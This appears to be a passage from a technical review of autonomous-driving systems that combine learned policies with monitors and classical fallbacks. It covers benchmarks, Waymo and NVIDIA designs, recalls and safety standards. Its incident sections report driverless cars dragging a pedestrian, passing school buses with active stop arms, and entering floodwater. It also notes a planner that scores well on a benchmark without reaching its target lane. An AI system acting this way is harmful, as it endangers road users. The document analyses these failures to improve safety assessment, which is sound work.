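Most of these planners choose actions using nearly the same measures the benchmark grades them on. PDM-Closed, Mosaic and SAH-Drive use scoring functions modelled on nuPlan's, and PDM+PPO scores its simulations with BehaviorBench's own formula. This gives them an advantage over a policy trained on a different reward, even if both drive equally safely. Mosaic does not depend on finely tuned weights, though, since halving or doubling the two main ones changed its val14 score by at most 0.33 points.

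A benchmark can also reward a planner that fails at the task. In interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed never reached the target lane but still scored about 62, because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. These scenes account for more than half of its total score of 42.

Near the top of the val14 ranking, the remaining failures are weak evidence about the planners. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation was at fault, for example because it started the car off the road, and in eight the IDM cars drove unsafely. They found no scene that required the car to negotiate a lane change. Le Large and colleagues likewise judged that no planner could have avoided 10 of Mosaic's 16 collisions, and that the benchmark had attributed two others to the wrong car.

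The interPlan scenes are harder, but there are only ten of each type, all designed by hand. Mosaic scored 29.8 in the accident scenes, equivalent to passing three of the ten, while each of its two planners scored zero on its own. Its overall lead of 10 points over FlowDrive\* is equivalent to eight scenes out of 80. If scores vary by about 40 points from scene to scene, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two planners tested on separate sets of 80 scenes would be about 12 points.

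The simulated traffic is the hardest part to judge. IDM cars ignore a car in the next lane even if the two lanes are about to merge, and replayed cars do not react to anything. BehaviorBench has more varied traffic, but self-play produced five of its eight kinds, and the benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs. Both nuPlan and BehaviorBench also give the planner the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so they do not test how it handles perception errors.

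The choice of simulated traffic can change which planner looks safer. In the 1,000 interactive scenes, PDM+PPO caused 5 collisions among IDM cars, fewer than PDM-Closed's 17. Among replayed human drivers, it caused 146, compared with 31 for PDM-Closed and 212 for the learned policy. Real drivers usually brake for a car that pulls out, but not always in time, so neither figure predicts how often the combined planner would cause a collision on a road.

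## Combined systems in service

Waymo's driverless taxis and NVIDIA's driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA both pair a learned driver with a separate safety component. The companies describe these designs only in outline. Crash counts and the documents US regulators publish after incidents give a better idea of how such systems perform in real traffic.

### Waymo's driver and its validation layer

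Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model that interprets each scene in two ways. A fast network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A slower vision-language model, which relates images to text, recognizes unusual circumstances, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses the results to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer in the car checks these trajectories.

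The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour. Waymo also trains the driver partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. Another model, which Waymo calls the Critic, flags poor driving in simulations and in recordings from the road. Unlike the critics in earlier sections, it evaluates finished drives. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged events, adds them to the training data and tests the retrained driver in simulation before releasing it.

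The validation layer acts as a safety filter. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes it as "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Software can check a braking limit with a formula, but to check whether the car may pass a bus, it must first determine whether the bus is a school bus with its red lights flashing. If a neural network makes that judgment, the check can be wrong, and the proofs for safety filters no longer apply.

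The decoder that generates Waymo's trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the plan and the check may share some mistakes, even though Waymo calls the validation layer independent. Waymo does not explain in either of its accounts what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

### NVIDIA's two parallel stacks

According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does most of the driving in the CLA, and a classical stack runs alongside it. An end-to-end system is a single jointly trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or steering command. A classical stack has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, which engineers can test one at a time. The combination is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road, remains responsible and serves as a further fallback.

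Public accounts of NVIDIA's system describe several ways of choosing between the stacks. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low, which is a switching rule. Se, who rode in the car with NVIDIA's Ali Kani, describes something closer to a filter. If the network finds a gap and proposes to turn right at a red light where a sign forbids it, the classical stack blocks the turn. *Navigating San Francisco*, a secondhand summary of a demonstration, says that both stacks propose trajectories and a final module chooses between them.

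The car may do all of these things. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) lists both "anomalies and uncertainty" and "safety guardrails", and shows either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan going to the controls. Using both tests would make sense, because a network can assign high confidence to an illegal turn, and low confidence can reveal trouble that no rule covers. But these accounts leave out the confidence threshold, the number of handovers and the conditions for returning control, which an outsider would need to judge the design.

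It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning the car's network has had. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA, describes a model that writes out its reasoning and plans about six seconds of driving. The model first learned from examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the quality of its reasoning by 45%, as graded by another AI model, and made its actions match its reasoning more often. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that predicted only trajectories. That difference includes the effect of adding reasoning, so it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning's contribution to the driving.

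NVIDIA states that Alpamayo is deployed on its end-to-end stack, while Se describes the open Alpamayo models as teachers and research tools rather than the complete production system. Both can be true if the car runs a smaller network trained to imitate Alpamayo, in which case reinforcement learning would have influenced the car's driving only indirectly. In its account of the CLA launch, NVIDIA emphasises learning from human driving. The car is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, but it illustrates how a carmaker can combine learned and classical driving.

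*MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco, 2026) describes a test drive through the city centre. The car handled manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and temporary lane markings without help, but on one right turn it moved so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. The rules in a classical stack can enforce "no right on red" more easily than they can specify how much room a cyclist needs to feel safe.

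### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo argues against relying on a single end-to-end network because engineers can't easily find out how it reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in an interview that Waymo had tried such systems but that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Neither the interview nor Waymo's August account includes test results to support this claim.

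Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards end-to-end driving, with systems they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. The technical case for it is that interfaces between separate programs discard information. A perception program might pass on a pedestrian's position and speed but not the wave that invites the car to go first. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that joint training removes these hand-built interfaces and lets the whole system improve with more data, but it describes current end-to-end systems as fragile in rare, dangerous situations. In *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, told Hawkins that such models handle speed bumps and lane changes less mechanically.

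The companies' training methods differ less than the argument suggests. Waymo also trains its model end to end, with corrections passing through all its parts, but it makes the model output an explicit description of objects and roads so that other software can check the plan. The main disagreement is over whether a car needs such a description and a separate component that can reject the plan. Huang thinks it does, because however capable Alpamayo is, "we don't know what it can't do". A supporter of end-to-end driving could reply that a check based on a simplified description will also block good manoeuvres.

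Road data don't settle this yet. According to Hawkins, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies entirely on end-to-end networks, has covered more than 8.5 billion miles and been implicated in 23 injuries and at least two deaths. Those figures can't be compared with Waymo's driverless record because Tesla's is a driver-assistance system, and its human drivers may have prevented other crashes. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that the company had tested its own system against Tesla's and found a similar number of driver takeovers. If so, the classical stack did not noticeably reduce takeovers. However, drivers also take over when a car hesitates or annoys them, while a safety stack is mainly meant to prevent rare crashes.

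Every company in this dispute has money at stake. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on testing, and Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour it because of this head start. Its newer rivals would gain if regulators accepted a faster route. Tesla avoids the cost of lidar by relying on cameras alone. NVIDIA sells the two-stack design to carmakers and also supplies chips to Tesla.

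### What Waymo's crash counts can show

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026. For each type of crash, it gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which can be used to calculate the approximate totals. For example, if 47 fewer crashes is a 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 crashes and Waymo had about 3.

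| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 305 | about 370 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 860 | about 155 |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Although there were only about three serious crashes, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the expected 50. If that expected number is right, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 82% to 99%. This is strong evidence that the whole service has fewer serious crashes than human drivers do.

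Waymo's published crash figures do not isolate the effect of the validation layer, because its cars also differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps, learned policy, remote staff and limits on where they drive. If removing the layer had doubled the cars' serious crashes from three to six, they would still have had 88% fewer than human drivers. The figures are therefore equally consistent with a layer that prevents half of all serious crashes and one that prevents none.

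Waymo could estimate the layer's benefit by recording every trajectory that the layer rejects and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it. Counting rejections alone would exaggerate the benefit, since many rejected trajectories would have ended harmlessly. The simulation's accuracy would depend on how realistically it modeled other road users' responses. Testing the layer by turning it off on public roads would be irresponsible and take too long. At about 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet needs 55 weeks to drive 220 million miles, and a difference between three crashes and six could easily be due to chance.

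Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are boarding.

### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her forward as it tried to pull over.

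Cruise's own account appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A collision detection subsystem was responsible for detecting crashes and choosing the car's response. In many cases it made the car pull over, and in others it kept the car where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It misclassified this impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. The harm after the first stop came from this fallback, regardless of what the car's learned components had done before then.

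A technical investigation by the engineering firm Exponent found that the car detected the other vehicle hitting the pedestrian but then failed to locate her, because most of her body was out of view of its lidar-based object detection (Carrier Management, 2024). After the car came to a halt, it could have made an emergency stop in place.

Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, since a stationary car can cause further crashes, but it is safe only if the car has accurate information about what is around and underneath it. After a collision, its sensor data and its model of the scene may be wrong. Dragging a person is also far worse than blocking a lane. If blocking a lane counts as a loss of 1 and dragging a person as a loss of 10,000, the car should move only if the chance that someone is in contact with it is below about 1 in 10,000. The chance can't be assumed to be that low when the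 car has just detected a pedestrian being thrown in front of it.

A better fallback would keep track of a person who disappears from view close to the car and treat that person as possibly underneath it. It would then keep the car still until someone had checked, unless staying was clearly more dangerous, as on a railway crossing. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and developed an update that, by its account, would have kept the car stationary. Because the circumstances were rare, the company spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations before deciding on the recall.

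### Stalled cars in a power cut

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that this is right. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

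Here the car's switching rule triggered a request for human help, and the staff answered too slowly. The arrangement dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. But all the cars share one group of staff, so an event that makes every car uncertain overwhelms them with requests. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits five minutes for an answer.

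Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. Extra remote staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

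Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also gives the learned driver more authority in an unusual situation. The 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that this is safe. Even if none of them led to a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about 1 in 2,300 crossings. Some of those cars may also have crossed only after a person confirmed the decision.

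A more complete design would let each car leave the junction and park without remote help. It would also limit the number of cars in an area based on how many requests the staff could handle if every car there became uncertain at once. Engineers could test this by simulating the whole fleet during an outage, since testing a single car at a dark signal would never produce a backlog.

### School buses

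US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While waiting for a school bus, a car could determine that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature had been in the software for some time, but it caused this behaviour only after a release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

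A courtesy feature thus took precedence over a traffic law because the predictions it relied on had changed. Waymo's account of the recall does not mention the validation layer. If that layer was checking these trajectories against traffic law, it did not reject them. Waymo might have found the conflict before the August release if it had retested every rule that uses the predictions. A stronger safeguard would be a rule that no feature for making progress can override, keeping the car stationary until the lights are off and the arm is back.

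By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize waiting for a school bus over keeping out of the way. But the violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on that case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on the other side of the road. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

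In this case the car was right to stop, and a human agent overruled it with a wrong answer. One improvement would be to let the car go only when both its detector and the agent find the signals inactive. If each wrongly clears an active bus 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will do so in 1 of 10,000 cases, compared with 1 in 100 if the agent's answer alone is enough. Requiring agreement means cars will sometimes wait behind a bus that has finished loading, but a needless wait does far less harm than hitting a child.

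NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after one incident, reasoning that at two million miles a week there had probably been others like it. In November 2026 it opened a further query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had not received a school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

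### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two more recalls in 2026 involved cars that failed to stop or turn away from a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that, in April, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down before driving in. Slowing down is reasonable when a car is unsure about a puddle, but a car that can't rule out deep water needs to stop or turn round while it still has room.

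In June, NHTSA published a recall notice for software that could let Waymo's cars enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. The planned remedy includes both better detection of the zones and software to keep the cars out of them.

In both cases, Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding, and it limited freeway driving. These restrictions are quick to introduce and don't require the car to recognise the danger, but they work only for hazards the company can anticipate from forecasts, maps or closure notices. They would not keep a car away from a road that a burst water main had flooded a few minutes earlier.

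## Testing the combined system and judging its safety case

Before a combined system goes into service, its makers have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. They usually do this with a *safety case*, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. For a combined system, the central claim is that the fallback can cope wherever the learned policy can't. Good results from testing the policy, the monitor and the fallback separately don't prove this, because the parts may fail in the same situations.

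ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, applies the idea behind the Simplex architecture to unmanned aircraft and deals with this problem directly. Designers work out the set $D_M$ of operating conditions in which they can show that a monitor will detect misbehaviour. They also work out the set $D_R$ in which they can show that a fallback will keep the aircraft safe. The system covers only the conditions in both sets:

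$$D_{\text{covered}}=D_M\cap D_R.$$

If the monitor works in 95% of situations and the fallback in 90%, both could work together in anywhere from 85% to 90%. Only testing both in the same situations can narrow this range. The situations where at least one of them fails could include every situation that the policy mishandles.

The covered set may consist of separate regions, such as waiting behind the delivery van and driving on after passing it. F3269 allows the system to operate only inside the covered set, so the car is not allowed to pass the van if no fallback works during the pass.

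### A failure calculation

Let $\lambda$ be the number of situations per hour that the policy would mishandle, $m$ the share of these that the monitor misses, and $f$ the share of the caught ones in which the fallback fails. Let $n$ be the number of needless handovers per hour and $r$ the risk that each one causes an accident. The combined system then has

$$F=\lambda\,[\,m+(1-m)f\,]+n\,r$$

accidents per hour, if every mishandled situation ends in an accident unless the fallback prevents it.

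In an invented example, a policy would mishandle one situation per 1,000 hours, a monitor misses 5% of these situations, and a fallback fails in 2% of those the monitor catches. The monitor also triggers one needless handover an hour, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident. The table shows the accidents per million hours for this system and for the same system with a fallback that fails in 30% of the situations the policy would mishandle.

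| Cause | Fallback fails in 2% | Fallback fails in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses the problem | 50 | 50 |
| The monitor catches it, but the fallback fails | 19 | 285 |
| A needless handover causes an accident | 10 | 10 |
| Total for the combined system | 79 | 345 |
| Policy alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Improvement | About 13 times | About 3 times |

A test of the fallback alone could easily miss the difference between the two columns. Suppose one test situation in 100 is of the kind the policy mishandles. A fallback that fails in 30% of those situations and 1.7% of the others would fail in 2% of the whole test, which is the rate the safety case assumes.

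A better monitor would not make up for the weaker fallback. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the system in the last column would be only 3.2 times safer than the policy, compared with 33 times for the system with the good fallback.

A more sensitive monitor can lead to more accidents. If a lower threshold halved the misses but caused ten needless handovers an hour, the system with the good fallback would have about 145 accidents per million hours instead of 79. With the original miss rate and 93 needless handovers an hour, it would be no safer than the policy alone.

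### Why both methods fail together

A fallback may do badly in the policy's hardest cases simply because those cases are hard for any driver. Often, though, both methods depend on something that has gone wrong. Let $\beta$ be the share of the policy's failures whose cause also disables the fallback, and $f_0$ the fallback's failure rate in the remaining cases. Then

$$f=\beta+(1-\beta)f_0.$$

With $f_0=2\%$, a $\beta$ of 29% raises $f$ to 30%. For the system above to stay at least ten times safer than the policy, $\beta$ can't be much more than 2%.

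Sensors are the most obvious shared cause of failure. If the policy, the monitor and the fallback all rely on one forward camera, low sun can hide an oncoming motorcycle from all three. An outdated map can mislead both methods in the same way. Shared models are harder to spot because each component may contain its own copy. In the earlier braking example, the decision module and the fallback both overestimated how well the brakes would work on a wet road.

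Some shared causes of failure don't appear in a diagram of the system. If the same engineers wrote the simulator, chose the monitor's threshold and designed the fallback's tests, a situation that none of them thought of is missing from all three. Assigning the fallback to a second team helps only partly if both teams work from the same list of hazards.

A shared computer can also cause both methods to fail together. Nesti and colleagues kept both on one chip because a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption. Their hypervisor also reserves cache and memory bandwidth for each side, so a busy neural network can't take the fallback's share. A broken chip or a failed power supply would still stop both.

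F3269 introduces its own shared point of failure, the input manager, which checks data before passing them to both the monitor and the fallback. It must reject impossible values and compare measurements with one another using known models of how the aircraft behaves. An error that passes these checks reaches both components meant to protect the aircraft, so an assessor should ask which errors could pass.

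Engineers can argue for independence by tracing every input of the policy, the monitor and the fallback to its source. Where two paths meet, the engineers need to show how the system would detect a fault there, or why the fallback could tolerate it. A fallback that needs only wheel speeds and brakes shares much less with the policy than one that plans a path around detected objects, but it can do less.

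They can also measure independence by running both methods in the same situations and counting joint failures. If the policy fails in 1% of situations and the fallback in 2%, independent failures would coincide in 2 of every 10,000. Mosaic's two planners failed together far more often than independence predicted. However, the count includes only failures whose causes the test can produce. For example, if a simulator gives both methods the exact position of every vehicle, a sensor can never cause them to fail together.

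### The test sequence

Each number in the failure calculation needs a test, and the order matters because the early tests supply situations for the later ones:

1. Run the policy alone, with the monitor recording its alarms but unable to act. Run the conventional method alone in the same situations.
2. Inject faults into the sensors, the policy, the monitor and the switch.
3. Force handovers from the worst states in which the fallback is supposed to work.
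4. Force handovers when nothing is wrong.
5. Run the whole system in closed loop.

The first test lets the policy crash, so it has to run in a simulator. It gives $\lambda$ and $m$, and it collects situations that the policy mishandles. Engineers can then measure $f$ by restarting each situation at the moment of the monitor's alarm, with the fallback in control. Nine successes in a row are enough to rule out a failure rate of 30% with 95% confidence, while supporting a rate below 2% takes 149. At one mishandled situation per 1,000 hours, collecting 149 requires about 17 years of simulated driving, which a simulator as fast as GigaFlow can complete in less than half an hour. Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers should verify a learned model before deployment.

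The injected faults should include some that look normal, such as a distance reading that freezes at a plausible value. Engineers should also make the policy return its output late, return nothing, or always choose the most harmful action available. ASTM's practice requires designers to detect failures of the safety components themselves and to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Measuring these delays on an idle computer isn't enough. Nesti and colleagues point out that hardware for neural networks is built for a short average response time, so individual outputs can take much longer, especially when several networks share an accelerator. At 20 m/s, a car travels 3 metres during an overlooked delay of 0.15 seconds, which is more than the braking car had to spare when its fallback took over.

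Random starting states seldom produce the worst handovers. If a state has six variables and the danger lies in the worst tenth of each, only one random start in a million falls there. Engineers should search for such states, for example with an optimiser that minimises the remaining margin, and add the states from the first test. They also need to check the moment of the switch, because the car may lurch if the policy is steering back into its lane and the fallback starts with the wheels straight. F3269 requires designers to prevent harmful jumps like this. It also requires a priority scheme for choosing among several fallbacks, so the test should check that a car alongside the van gets the fallback that works from there.

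Needless handovers are easier to test because engineers can trigger them at any time. By the earlier rule for rare failures, about 300,000 of them without an accident would support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 per handover. The surrounding traffic has to react realistically in these tests, since the main danger of sudden braking may be a collision with the car behind.

Triggering the fallback as late as possible keeps needless handovers rare. One of F3269's examples is the automatic system that prevents US Air Force F-16s from crashing into the ground. The pilot acts as the unverified controller, and an autopilot takes over only when impact is imminent. It hands control back once the flight path is clear of the terrain. Acting so late leaves little time to make up for a delay or a wrong altitude.

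Before the last test, engineers should use the earlier measurements to predict the number of accidents and write the prediction down. In 100,000 hours, the system with the good fallback should have about 8 accidents and the one with the weak fallback about 35. A result near 35 when the calculation predicted 8 means that the parts interact in a way the separate tests missed. The runs should use traffic that the policy didn't train with, include any driver or remote operator the system relies on, and last long enough to show repeated switching.

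F3269 is meant to let designers upgrade the unverified part after certification with few changes to the approval. But a retrained policy fails in different situations, so engineers have to measure $\lambda$, $m$ and $f$ again.

### Comparisons to demand

A report on a combined system should include at least four results from the same scenes: the policy alone, the conventional method alone, the combination, and the combination with its switching rule replaced by an uninformed one. Without the first two, a reader can't tell whether the combination outperforms the better of its two components.

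Comparison with the uninformed switch shows whether the timing of the handovers matters. Suppose each handover in the failure calculation lasts six minutes, so the fallback has control for about a tenth of the time. A switch that chose those periods at random would put the fallback in control in only a tenth of the hard cases. The system would have about 912 accidents per million hours, compared with 79 with the real monitor. If a published system does no better than its random counterpart, its monitor contributes nothing, and any gain comes from using the fallback more.

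The random switch should match the real one in the share of time spent under each method and in the typical length of a handover, because rapid switching can itself cause harm. For systems whose fallback can only slow down or stop, an always-on switch, which hands over at every opportunity, is also a useful comparison. It shows how much of the safety comes from caution alone and how much that caution reduces progress.

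Any extra check in the combined system also needs a control. The tests of Mosaic included one, in which each planner ran alone with the shared verifier, but the tests of PDM+PPO did not.

Results for individual scenes are more informative than averages. For example, the combined system might avoid 20 of the policy's crashes and cause 5 new ones. If combining made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the system avoided 55 crashes and caused 40, the net gain would still be 15 fewer crashes, but the chance would rise to about 15%. The 40 new crashes would also be worth examining, because they show where the handovers do harm.

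### What standards and regulators ask

Most standards for such designs are voluntary. F3269 uses "shall" for what designers must do to comply and "should" for good practice. It requires the covered set, the timing analysis and the detection of component failures. It only recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and the prevention of rapid switching, although the failure calculation shows that needless handovers can cancel the whole benefit. It also recommends against using the fallback as a substitute for a well-designed policy.

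ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a detector can't recognise an unusual vehicle. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them, and requires evidence that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazards is acceptably low. Shared blind spots are among the unknown hazards, which are the hardest to find by testing. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it but sets no particular tests or pass marks.

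The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning focuses on the learned component and sets objectives for the training data, the training process and the evidence that a model generalises. The 2024 edition covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it offers limited help with agents trained that way.

China has gone further and made its requirements compulsory. Its standard GB 44721-2026 applies to new Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Level 3 systems need a driver to take over when prompted, while Level 4 systems do all the driving within their operating conditions. Manufacturers may not produce, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, according to the guide *Chinese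 Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

The standard requires a *minimal-risk strategy*, a fallback for when the system can't continue. In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, Tang (2026) interviewed Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters. Sun said a Level 3 car should aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, while a Level 4 car should reach a safe area away from traffic, which he calls the higher requirement. Stopping in the lane therefore falls short of the goal at either level. Reaching the roadside requires working steering and reliable perception, so this fallback shares more components with the policy than simple braking does. An assessor should also ask how the car recognises when moving would be dangerous, as it was after the Cruise collision.

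At Level 3, the driver is also a fallback, and the car has to check that the driver is available. Sun told Tang that the car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat and wearing a belt, and must judge fitness to drive from at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head. Each judgement may take up to 30 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels a kilometre. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the February draft required the car to carry out the minimal-risk strategy if the driver didn't respond to a takeover request.

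The standard requires the whole system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Manufacturers have to run simulations, track tests and road tests during development. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* reports that they must also submit a safety file describing the system's architecture, the risks they have identified and the measures against them, and that the standard includes a 17-page appendix for this file. Inspectors then review the file and confirm the car's abilities in tests, which include encounters with electric bicycles. A system could meet the whole-system requirement despite a weak fallback, because a good policy may rarely need it. The safety file is therefore the natural place for an assessor to look for evidence about the fallback.

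Local rules can add requirements for what happens after the stop. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require operators to send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. Each vehicle must have its own remote safety officer by default, but one officer may supervise up to three vehicles with official approval. This limits the kind of backlog that formed in San Francisco's power cut.

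A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* lists duties similar to China's, including safety management, safety documentation, testing and monitoring after deployment.

| Document | Applies to | Binding? |
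|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Unmanned aircraft | Only if an authority or contract requires it |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| European guidance on machine learning | Aviation | No |
| GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and 4 vehicles in China | Yes, from 1 July 2027 |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Automated vehicles | In countries that apply them or write them into national law |

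Rules written specifically for learned driving are still drafts. In November 2026, a Chinese standards committee published proposals for developing and testing end-to-end driving systems, with comments due by 10 December. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* classes them as guidance, so they would not be mandatory even when final.

### Accepting or rejecting the claim

An assessor who has to decide whether the fallback covers the policy's limits will often receive evidence for a weaker claim.

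| Evidence offered | Weakness | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The combined system had few accidents | The policy may rarely have needed help | The number of handovers and the outcome of each |
| The fallback succeeded in 98% of its tests | The average can hide the hard cases | Its results in the situations the policy mishandled |
| A proof covers every state in the recoverable set | The proof depends on the model | Braking, delays and sensor errors measured in the worst permitted conditions |
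| Different teams wrote the two methods | They may share sensors, maps and assumptions | A trace of all shared inputs and a count of joint failures |
| An earlier version passed | The new policy fails in different situations | The same tests repeated with the new policy |

Even if the accident rate looks good, reviewers should reject the safety case if the policy fails in a known situation where no fallback works, unless the system reliably avoids that situation. They should also reject it if there is a shared fault that nothing in the system would detect. The safety case also needs new evidence after approval. Hodge and colleagues argue that a system should log every violation of its safety requirements in operation, because such violations can invalidate the safety case, and that its makers should decide in advance how to respond to the monitor's alerts.

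For the car behind the van, the operator accepts at most one at-fault collision per million passes. If the policy would misjudge one pass in 1,000, the monitor and fallback together may let only one in 1,000 of those misjudged passes end in a collision. A monitor that misses 5% of them lets through 50 times that many, however good the fallback is. Supporting the one-in-1,000 figure would take about 3,000 misjudged passes without a collision, covering different oncoming vehicles, road surfaces and sensor faults. Without that evidence, an assessor should approve the car to wait behind the van but not to overtake it.
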